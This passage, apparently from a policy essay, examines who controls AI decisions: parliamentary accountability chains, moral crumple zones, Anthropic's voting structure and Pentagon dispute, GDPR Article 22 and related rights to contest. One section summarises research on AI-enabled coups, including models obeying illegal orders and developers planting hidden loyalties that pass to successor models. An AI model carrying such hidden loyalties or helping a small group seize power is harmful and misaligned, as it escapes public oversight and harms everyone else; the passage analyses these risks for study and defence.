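| Override rate | The share of reviewed cases overridden, by overseer, hour of the shift and group of affected people | The rate is near zero while planted errors get through, or it falls steadily during a shift |
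| Accuracy of overrides | The share that a second reviewer judges correct, with the share of errors caught and of sound decisions reversed | Half or fewer are correct, unless the errors removed are much worse than the errors added |

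## Checking whom the responsible human answers to

An overseer who can change decisions may still use that power badly, or on behalf of the wrong people. Defenders of the some-human reading have a good answer, at least for governments. Voters choose the parliament, the minister answers to parliament, and the official who decides a case works for the minister. If each can correct the next, everyone can exercise control through that one official, without needing a personal veto or a vote on every system.

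### From the voter to the caseworker

Political scientists describe this arrangement as a chain of delegation. The book *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, which compares 17 West European countries, distinguishes four stages. Voters delegate to members of parliament, parliament delegates to a prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet divides the work among its ministers, and ministers delegate to civil servants. Accountability runs in the opposite direction, from civil servants back to voters.

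Suppose a caseworker in a welfare office wrongly stops a family's benefit. The family complains to its member of parliament, who questions the minister. The minister can order the office to change its practice. If the minister refuses, parliament can bring down the government, and voters can replace the parliament. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, think authority is legitimate only if people can trace it through an unbroken chain like this one, in which responsibility rests with humans whom others can sanction or remove. Their reason is that an office can replace a program but can't hold it responsible. They don't claim that people judge better than software.

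The defence also explains why a minister does not need to be an expert. As *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) notes, legislatures already depend on agencies with far more expertise, and the law limits what those agencies may do. A health minister can answer for a medicines regulator without understanding pharmacology, so perhaps a minister can answer for a scoring system without understanding machine learning.

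The chain has weaknesses even without AI. Strøm (2000) argues that parliamentary systems may be good at keeping unsuitable people out of office but are less reliable at controlling what people do once they are there. He also thinks these systems suffer from ineffective accountability and a lack of transparency. Software that handles thousands of cases out of sight adds to these problems.

The chain also starts only with voters. Let V be the set of people who can vote for the parliament, and let G(d) again be everyone whom decision d affects. One official's control can stand in for everyone's only if:

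G(d) ⊆ V

Every affected person must also be a voter. A welfare office comes fairly close to meeting this condition; the exceptions are children and foreign residents. An immigration office that scores visa applicants fails almost completely, because hardly any of them can vote in the country they are applying to.

### What an AI system does to each link

When the welfare office starts using software to flag suspicious claims, it adds a fifth delegation, from the civil servant to the system. This also strains the other four.

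| Link | How the chain normally works | What can break it | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and parliament | Voters judge their representatives at elections | Voters don't know that the system exists, or its harms show only across thousands of cases | Is there a public record of the system and its results? |
| Parliament and the government | Members question ministers and pass laws | The system changes between reviews, or a political choice passes as a routine purchase | Did parliament authorise this use, and who reports back to it? |
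| Ministers within the government | Each minister answers for a set of services | One department builds a system that another uses | Can the minister who answers for the service change the system? |
| Ministers and civil servants | Ministers give instructions and officials explain their work | A supplier controls the model, or nobody left in the office could do the work without it | Can officials explain, alter and replace the system? |
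| Civil servants and the system | There was no such link before | Officials defer to outputs, and the system cannot bear responsibility | Does a person with time and authority decide the serious cases? |

A public list of government systems can leave out information that voters need. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's AI register, found that the register gives affected people little insight into how officials make decisions, where they have discretion or how anyone might challenge a harm. A parliament's information can also be out of date. Engin and colleagues point out that a parliament that checks oversight once a session is reviewing a historical record, and the system may have changed many times since.

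Scotland and Wales run their own health services, but the UK Parliament controls data protection and the regulation of medical devices, including AI. A Scottish patient who dislikes an AI system in a hospital may therefore complain to a minister who runs the hospital but can't change the rules for the AI.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, shows how badly a chain of accountability can fail in a working democracy. According to Engin and colleagues, human review of the notices disappeared step by step, and hundreds of thousands of debts later turned out to be unlawful. Australia had elections, a parliament and responsible ministers throughout, but it took a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, to establish who was accountable. Its 2023 report provided some correction, but very late for people who had already paid.

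After a failure like this, a minister can apologise, explain and reform. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), an article on how AI shifts power, argues that an AI system has no comparable way to acknowledge an error and try to regain acceptance. A person must do so on its behalf, and that person needs to know what went wrong.

Better software can weaken the last link further. An official needs a very good reason to overrule a system that is right 99 times in 100, so officials will tend to defer. Engin and colleagues conclude that, however accurate the system becomes, a human must actually make the decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible harm or moral judgement that nobody can spell out in advance. They reject using a second AI system to do the checking, since this makes the chain longer without ending it in a person.

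Critics reply that algorithms can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge. Engin and colleagues agree, but say these qualities improve the decision without making anyone answerable for it. If the software would wrongly refuse benefits to fewer families than a human would, keeping the human means that some families will lose their benefits so that a person can be responsible for the refusals. Engin and colleagues accept that declining to use a capable system can also fail the public, so the conflict is hard to settle by principle alone.

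Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people at the start of the chain view such delegation. About 1,200 people in the UK read short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Officials did the work in some versions, and AI did it with clear benefits in others. Some of the AI versions also described a risk, such as the government becoming unable to manage without AI. The benefits alone raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but they also made people feel that they were losing control over government decisions. Adding the risk of dependency raised this feeling to 5.43 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.14 when officials did the work.

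Unsurprisingly, a paragraph of warnings worried people. Even the versions with only benefits reduced people's sense of control, though feeling a loss of control is different from losing it. A government therefore can't assume that a more efficient service will reassure voters that they are still in charge.

### Blame without control

A chain of accountability can also end at the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator when an automated system fails, even though the operator had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

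One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water to the steam generators. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they turned off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

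Within two weeks of the accident, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made the accident worse. But the plant's managers had known about problems with the pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and its designers had failed to give the operators the information they needed.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had misclassified her, and its autonomous mode disabled the automatic braking that would probably have stopped the car in time. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber. She may have been looking at her phone, so she bore some blame. But Elish objects that attention shifted to her from people who had at least as much control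 over what the car did.

Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because the structure of the system produces it. Automation handles the routine work and leaves rare emergencies to a human, who is therefore always close by when something goes wrong. She contrasts these accidents with those involving the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not have known about the malfunction, and the public learned of it only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Moral crumple zones are more likely after a sudden, public accident in which the operator seems to have had a chance to intervene, as an overseer with an override button nearly always will.

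By tradition, ministers also bear responsibility for every decision in their department, including thousands they never saw. But they can change the department's rules, staff and budget, and they sought the job knowing what it involved. The caseworker who clears flagged claims usually can't change any of these. Comparing what an overseer must answer for with what they could have changed can reveal a moral crumple zone before an accident happens. If a contract makes the caseworker liable for wrong flags but only the supplier can alter the model, the office has probably created one.

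### Weak and strong democratic control

Bogiatzis-Gibbons thinks that holding individuals accountable is not enough, even when the right person takes the blame, because it comes too late for the people already harmed and misses harms that no single decision caused. For example, after Kentucky withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, social work there remained automated and its staff had lost skills. He therefore proposes two standards of democratic control, a weak one for governments and a strong one for all consequential AI.

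Weak democratic control has three conditions. The state must be open about the AI systems it uses. It must use them under valid laws that voters can influence through fair elections. And an authority independent of the executive branch must supervise them.

To meet these conditions, citizens must know at least that a system exists and what it can do, and should also know its purpose and where its data came from. Bogiatzis-Gibbons would let security services withhold some details for a time, but not the existence of a system. He argues that foreign governments are often more likely to discover a secret system than the citizens it watches, and that people can't debate a programme they have never heard of.

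The legal condition requires parliament to authorise a particular use, or a range of uses, in proportion to what is at stake. A welfare office could not buy a fraud-detection system the way it buys word-processing software. He borrows his model of supervision from the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen, who proposed a separate "control" branch of government that could audit and censure officials. Taiwan partly adopted the idea. Most countries won't rewrite their constitutions for AI, so he suggests an agency that could stop, restrict or change a system. The legislature would appoint its board, whose members could be removed only for good cause.

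Weak control would repair several links in the parliamentary chain, but it doesn't cover private companies. Strong democratic control covers them and gives a say to the people who take part in an activity, use it or are affected by it. These people would mainly decide which uses to permit and sometimes how a workplace may use a system. Warehouse workers, for instance, could help decide how their employer tracks them. The decisions would be binding, but they would not extend to choosing training data or accuracy measures. Bogiatzis-Gibbons would leave many of the wider decisions to citizens' assemblies.

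Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts several limits on his principle. States are the main bodies that can enforce such decisions, and they are very unlikely to let foreigners vote, although AI affects people across borders. Democratic decisions are also expensive, and the term "AI system" covers thousands of unimportant algorithms, so the number of decision-making bodies must be limited. It is also hard to say exactly who is affected. These concessions make the proposal more realistic, but they bring strong control closer to control by citizens. A borrower whose foreign bank buys the lender's model would still have to rely on international forums that Bogiatzis-Gibbons expects to have little binding power.

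Some critics fear that public control would stifle innovation. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that the public would not guide every technical choice, and that states have limited other technologies without ending progress. Others think new bodies would compete with parliaments and courts, or would lack the knowledge to decide well. He answers that a law can give such a body a fixed task and a time limit, and that the body can hear expert witnesses. He adds that the experts must include rivals, since a single group of advisers could steer the result. This reply seems fair for disputes about values and permitted uses, but it is less convincing when the dispute is about whether a system is dangerous, because rival experts may leave the public as uncertain as before.

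In *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann responds to the objection that democracies decide badly by arguing that corporate boards and technology elites decide worse, and that the remedy is to repair democratic institutions. She also argues that the belief that a few firms have already won is self-fulfilling, because power stays where it is if the public does nothing. She offers little evidence that boards decide worse. The case for public control is stronger if it rests on whom the decision-makers answer to, since a company could decide well for years and still give outsiders no way to correct it.

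### Voting power at Anthropic

The lender's credit officer answers to managers, who answer to directors, who answer to shareholders. Applicants are not part of this chain unless they own shares. Voters can influence the lender only through laws and regulators. A company that develops a widely used AI model has the same structure, but its decisions can affect many more people.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out its voting arrangements in a filing on 26 October 2026, shortly before it went public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters,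 enough to outvote all other shareholders combined.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the founders, elects a majority of the directors, and Lichtenberg reports that its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The trustees therefore act as a check on the founders, but it is hard to say who checks the trustees. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post written before the listing, loops (2026) notes that the trustees elect their own successors and that the trust agreement is not public. Tracing authority over Claude upwards thus leads to two small groups that neither the users nor the wider public chose.

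The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. That could protect safety work or long-term research when investors want faster profits. Popular AI also warns that a small group's judgements about safety, access and acceptable use may shape Claude for years.

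Giving every share one vote would not solve this problem, because power would shift to investment funds and other large shareholders, who don't represent Claude's users either and may care less about safety. Both Anthropic's structure and this alternative easily satisfy the some-human reading. Strong democratic control would require the public to have binding power over some of the company's decisions, whoever held the shares.

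### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US government each claimed the right to decide what the military could delegate to Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the events from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

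On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, and Anthropic went to court.

The government can appeal to the chain of accountability. Voters elected the president, who chose Hegseth, and Congress makes the laws on surveillance and war. Anthropic's executives answer to none of these people, so it seems odd for them to forbid something the law allows. The government also has a practical argument, and its central point, as Eastman (2026) summarises it in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, is that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations.

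Anthropic's supporters can accept all of this and still object to the label. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, but calling the supplier a security risk is a much harsher step. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes the company's argument, in its rehearing request, that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The company also says that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that it also argues American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

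"Any lawful use" is also weaker than it may appear, because it permits whatever the legislature has not yet forbidden, whereas weak democratic control requires the legislature to authorise a use of AI before the state adopts it. The government has the better claim to decide, but that doesn't show that the executive should decide without a specific law. Neither side speaks for everyone affected. Americans under surveillance can vote, but only those who know about the surveillance can vote against it, and a person abroad targeted by a weapon has no vote.

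The two sides may disagree less about the limits than about who enforces them. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer writing about AI in targeting, thinks the department already applies a form of meaningful human control, though in a disjointed way. He wants it to adopt the standard openly and stop relying on the phrase "human in the loop", which sets no minimum for how much a person must contribute. If it did, a contract ban on autonomous killing might matter less, provided someone outside the department could check compliance.

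On 25 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to integrate Claude presented a national security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing among other things that the decision conflicts with a federal court's ruling in California on a parallel designation, as Bot Mutiny reports. The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. These courts are deciding whether the government used its powers lawfully, not who ought to set the limits on autonomous weapons.

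### Power that needs few helpers

Anthropic could refuse Hegseth's demand because the Pentagon needed something from it. Large abuses of power have usually needed the cooperation of many people. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to control the streets, police to arrest opponents and clerks to keep the ministries running, and any of them may refuse.

AI could remove this obstacle by doing the helpers' work. Suppose a plot needs 20 people, each of whom has a 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the plot goes ahead with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI systems replace all but three of them, the probability rises to 0.9³, or about 73%. Real refusals are not independent, since a soldier who sees others refuse is more likely to do the same. That probably makes large groups less predictable, but it doesn't help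 once AI has replaced the group.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could deploy military or government systems that are loyal to the leader personally and obey illegal orders. A model's developers could give it a hidden loyalty to themselves, which it might pass on to the models it helps create. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking.

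In each case, humans firmly control the AI. The plotters gain control and everyone else loses it, but the some-human reading does not count this as a failure. A system that always obeys its overseer is safer if the main fear is a machine that nobody controls, but more dangerous if the overseer is the threat.

There are good reasons to doubt that a coup would be easy. Rival companies and states also have powerful models, and cheaper ones spread quickly. Soldiers still do most of the work of holding territory. Defenders of a constitution could also use AI to expose a plot. These reasons are most convincing while no group has a large lead and armed forces consist mainly of people, but either condition could change.

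The proposed remedies also have drawbacks. Davidson and colleagues want systems that refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for several institutions. Wider access makes a monopoly less likely but gives more people the chance to misuse a dangerous capability. A system that refuses illegal orders takes some control away from its overseer, so supporting this remedy means accepting that more human control is not always better. The system may also misjudge which orders are illegal.

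Many specialists take the general danger seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Those who rated "power centralization" gave it, on average, an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if organisations and governments took no further measures, and 11% if they took practical and cost-effective ones. The category included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion could count as catastrophic, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of a coup.

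Most people might also lose power without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people. A government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does most of the work and brings in most of the revenue, that reason weakens. Companies and governments that keep humans in important roles may also lose out to competitors that don't, so replacing humans with AI could make sense for each organization and still leave most people with less influence.

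Critics object that people would keep their votes, property and legal rights, and could use AI advisers to defend them. If those advisers really served their users, it is unclear why the users would let their influence disappear. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that an adviser may help one person see the problem without helping millions act together, and that a right is worth less when nobody with power needs its holder's cooperation. This reply is weaker if courts and elections would still restrain governments and companies that no longer needed workers or soldiers, but there is little direct evidence on whether they would.

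Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, because people may retain real decision rights, other options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when there is no realistic way to restore human influence. Someone judging a single deployment can ask a similar question, such as whether a welfare office would still have staff who knew how to do the work if a new minister wanted it to stop using its system next month.

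## Giving each affected person a right to refuse or contest

Legal rights to refuse or contest a decision are the most practical form of control by everyone affected. Each person can use them alone, without waiting for an election or persuading anyone else. A visa applicant could have such rights even if she cannot vote out the minister whose office scores her application, and so could a loan applicant, who has no vote on who runs the bank. European law has included some of these rights since 1995, long before most lenders used machine learning.

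### Four powers over one's own case

Consent, opting out, explanation and contestation let a person change different things, although they are often grouped as "individual rights". The table shows these differences for someone who applies to the lender.

| Power | What the applicant can change | What the applicant cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Consent beforehand | Whether the system scores them | The outcome, since the lender may refuse to lend without a score |
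| Opting out to a human decision | Who or what decides their case | How that human decides |
| Explanation | What they know, and therefore what they do next | The decision itself |
| Contestation afterwards | The outcome, if the challenge succeeds | The objective and usually the rules |

None of these powers lets an affected person change the system's objective, and even a successful challenge may leave the rules unchanged. An applicant who proves that the lender used an old income figure gets her loan, but the next applicant with an old income figure has to bring the same challenge unless the lender also corrects its data.

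Opting out can also leave a person worse off. The human decision may take three weeks instead of three seconds, and if credit officers make more mistakes than the software, the applicant faces a higher risk of a wrong decision. She may still want the choice, for example because her circumstances are unusual and she expects a person to understand them.

Contestation requires more than human intervention, though both involve a person looking at the case. If a credit officer reopens the file, sees the same outdated income figure and confirms the refusal, a human has intervened but nobody has dealt with the applicant's objection. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest cannot be reduced to human intervention or to a general protest against the result. *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* treats contestation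 as the core remedy and transparency as something people need in order to use it.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way (DPO Centre, *Article 22*). A deployer may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

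Under the contract and consent exceptions, the deployer must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the automation must provide its own suitable safeguards.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition or a right that people have to invoke, and Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) explain in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that it can be read either way. If it is a prohibition, a lender that automates refusals outside the exceptions breaks the law even if nobody complains. If it is a right, the lender breaks the law only when an applicant objects, which those who have never heard of the score will not do.

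The word "solely" creates a larger problem. Suppose the lender has a credit officer consider every refusal. The decisions are no longer solely automated, so Article 22 no longer applies. Applicants get the human intervention that the article would have given them, but lose their right under it to contest the result. They keep more general rights, such as seeing the data the lender holds and correcting errors in it. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide by a London public-sector technology body and a law firm, describes how human review has the same two roles in UK law. It helps to determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it serves as a safeguard.

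Article 22 therefore lets a deployer provide a human overseer instead of giving everyone affected a right to contest. Overseers do not reliably catch mistakes, however. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals often overruled a system's advice but still passed on its discrimination, and the applicants they rejected would have had no right to contest under Article 22.

### The SCHUFA ruling

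The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score, and it gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the lending decisions.

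If that argument had succeeded, neither company would have owed her much. The bank did not know how the score worked, and the agency, which did, would not have counted as a decision-maker. The court held instead that producing the score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges also said that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so people do not have to invoke it individually.

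So a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision if that person nearly always follows the score. But the court did not say how "strongly" the decision must draw on the score for the article to apply. A credit officer who rejects a fifth of the system's suggestions may be enough to take the lender outside the article, whether or not those rejections are sound. The ruling also places the duties on whoever makes the score, such as a credit agency, which can correct the score but can't grant the loan.

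In February 2025 the same court decided a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated assessment had led a phone company to refuse a customer a contract costing ten euros a month. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

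Penalties can be severe when no human reviews a decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million under Articles 22 and 13, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could end their access permanently. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber has appealed, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

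### The pending amendment

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The proposal would have turned the exceptions to the ban into a list of permitted uses. It would also have let a company call automation "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. Lenders could then have relied on the contract exception much more easily, though applicants would have kept their right to contest decisions.

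The change met opposition from member states. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped it. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and was heading into negotiations on the final law, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR proposals, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Until the institutions agree on a text, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply.

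### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

Britain has already moved further than the Commission proposed. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions took full effect on 5 February 2026, organisations may generally automate significant decisions, with tighter limits on using sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK data protection regulator, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, describes this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

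The safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision. The word "meaningful" helps, because a clerk's signature alone no longer exempts a case. But a minister may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that treat certain kinds of case as having or lacking meaningful human involvement.

The same Act applies a substantive test of human involvement to most organisations but a looser, nominal one to the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The protection would therefore not apply if an officer could have stepped in, even if none ever did.

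The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the regulator's study of recruitment, applies the general rule to job applicants. The regulator found that many employers were making solely automated decisions, although most thought their software only supported human ones. In its case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green. A manager trained to review everyone reads the green files but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them, so the decision is automated for the rejected candidates and human for the successful ones. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement, because designers do their work before anyone applies and cannot alter a particular result.

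It is sensible to apply the test to one candidate at a time. But the regulator also told employers they may either involve a human meaningfully, which takes the decision outside the rules, or automate it with the safeguards. A candidate who gets a careful but mistaken human review may therefore have fewer rights than one rejected by software alone.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found the wider system inadequate in September 2026. It noted in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people often don't know AI is being used in ways that affect them, and that gaps between regulators leave some without redress. The committee wants stronger rules on automated decisions and holds that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not sufficient, according to its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). It also proposed a duty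 to disclose and explain the use of any AI system with significant effects, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). That duty would depend on how a system affects people, so adding a human reviewer would not remove it.

Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that a person affected by a decision needs to know that AI was involved, understand enough to challenge its role, and have somewhere effective to take the challenge. Giving the operator an override button, even one that works perfectly, meets none of these needs.

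The government had two months to reply to the committee. It had made no commitments when the deadline passed, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The regulator's final guidance on automated decisions was still "forthcoming" in mid-November, according to *AdTech 3.0* (Information Commission's Office, 2026).

### Rights that survive a human reviewer

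Article 86 of the EU's AI Act avoids the problem with "solely" because it covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even when a human makes the final choice. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Since the article concerns only high-risk systems, it may have little practical effect until the Act's postponed rules for those systems apply.

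Under Article 86, a refused applicant could learn that their score relied on an old debt, but the AI Act gives them no right to make anyone reconsider. For consumer loans, a separate EU directive lets borrowers demand both an explanation and a human review whenever a credit check involves automated processing, even in part. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. This seems a better model than Article 22, because a lender cannot avoid it by adding a human reviewer to the credit check.

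California has taken a different approach. Regulations under its consumer privacy law cover automated decision-making used for significant decisions about things like work, housing, education, health care and lending. Businesses already using the technology must comply from 1 January 2027. Businesses must notify people before using it, explain it on request and generally allow them to opt out. A business may withhold the opt-out for some hiring decisions, or if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The state exempts data covered by a federal financial privacy law, which probably excludes many bank loans.

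| Rule | Does a real human decision-maker remove the right? | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless the human draws strongly on an automated score | Human intervention, a hearing for their view, contestation |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful | Information, representations, human intervention, contestation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | An explanation |
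| California's regulations | Yes, if the human understands the output, considers other relevant information and can change the decision | Notice, an explanation, and an opt-out or a human appeal |

### Pettit on domination and contestation

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to think that contestation can be more than a complaints procedure. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if that person never does. He calls this domination. A slave with a kind master may do what he likes all day, but only because the master lets him.

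On his account, power is not arbitrary if it has to follow the interests and ideas of the people it affects. Their being able to contest any decision effectively ensures this. Their consent does not, because nobody consents to most laws, and people sometimes consent to being dominated. To contest a decision effectively, people need reasons from decision-makers that they can dispute, a channel for raising objections, and a suitable forum to hear them.

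A lender that reconsiders refusals as a favour would still dominate its applicants, but it would do so much less, or not at all, if it had to answer them before an independent body. Article 22 provides a channel for objections and, since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, better access to reasons. Its weakest part is the forum. The deployer provides the human intervention, so the first person to hear an objection works for the organisation that made the decision. Regulators and courts are more independent but slower.

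A right to contest decisions gives people a real but limited form of control. Pettit has compared voters to authors and people who contest public decisions to editors, who can send back a bad article without having written a word. The limits show in the cases of three applicants the lender refuses. Ana could repay the loan, but the system counted somebody else's debt as hers. Ben's and Chloe's scores are accurate, but Ben wants the loan anyway and Chloe thinks no lender should consider postcodes.

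If good challenges reliably succeed, Ana has control over whether the lender refuses her on false information, because she can set that goal and attain it, as Chin and colleagues require. Ben gains no control, and few people would say he should. Chloe also gains none, because the system followed its rules and she objects to the rules themselves. Her objection may be the most important of the three. Contesting the decision gives her control only if whoever hears her challenge can strike down a rule as well as correct a case, as a court can when a rule breaks discrimination law.

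How much control a right to contest gives also depends on timing. Ana has had some control over the lender's decision if it corrects her refusal within a week, but only a remedy if it apologises after the house has gone to another buyer. The Uber drivers' complaints led to a fine at least four years after the conduct, and a fine doesn't give anyone back their account or lost income. It probably helps future drivers most, if companies behave better because they expect to be challenged.

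The political theorist John McCormick objects that Pettit's forums, such as courts and expert tribunals, give elites the final word. Pettit can reply that judges who must give reasons dominate people less than a lender who doesn't have to, and that he wants elections too. But the objection is stronger when few ordinary people reach these forums.

### How many people contest decisions, and how often they win

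There are no good statistics on how many people use Article 22, partly because many people entitled to use it don't know that software decided their case. There are better statistics for health insurance in the United States, but they cover all refusals, whether or not software played a part, so they show how people use a right of appeal in general.

KFF, an American health policy research group, found that in 2023 Medicare Advantage plans (private insurance for mostly older people) refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed. In plans sold on the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, people appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims that year, and insurers upheld 56% of the refusals they reconsidered.

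Although about 82% of the Medicare appeals succeeded, they reversed only about 9.6% of all refusals (0.117 × 0.817). People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so one can't assume that 82% of the other refusals were wrong too. But if the people who didn't appeal would have won only a quarter as often, about 18% of all refusals would have been wrong and never corrected, nearly twice the share that appeals reversed.

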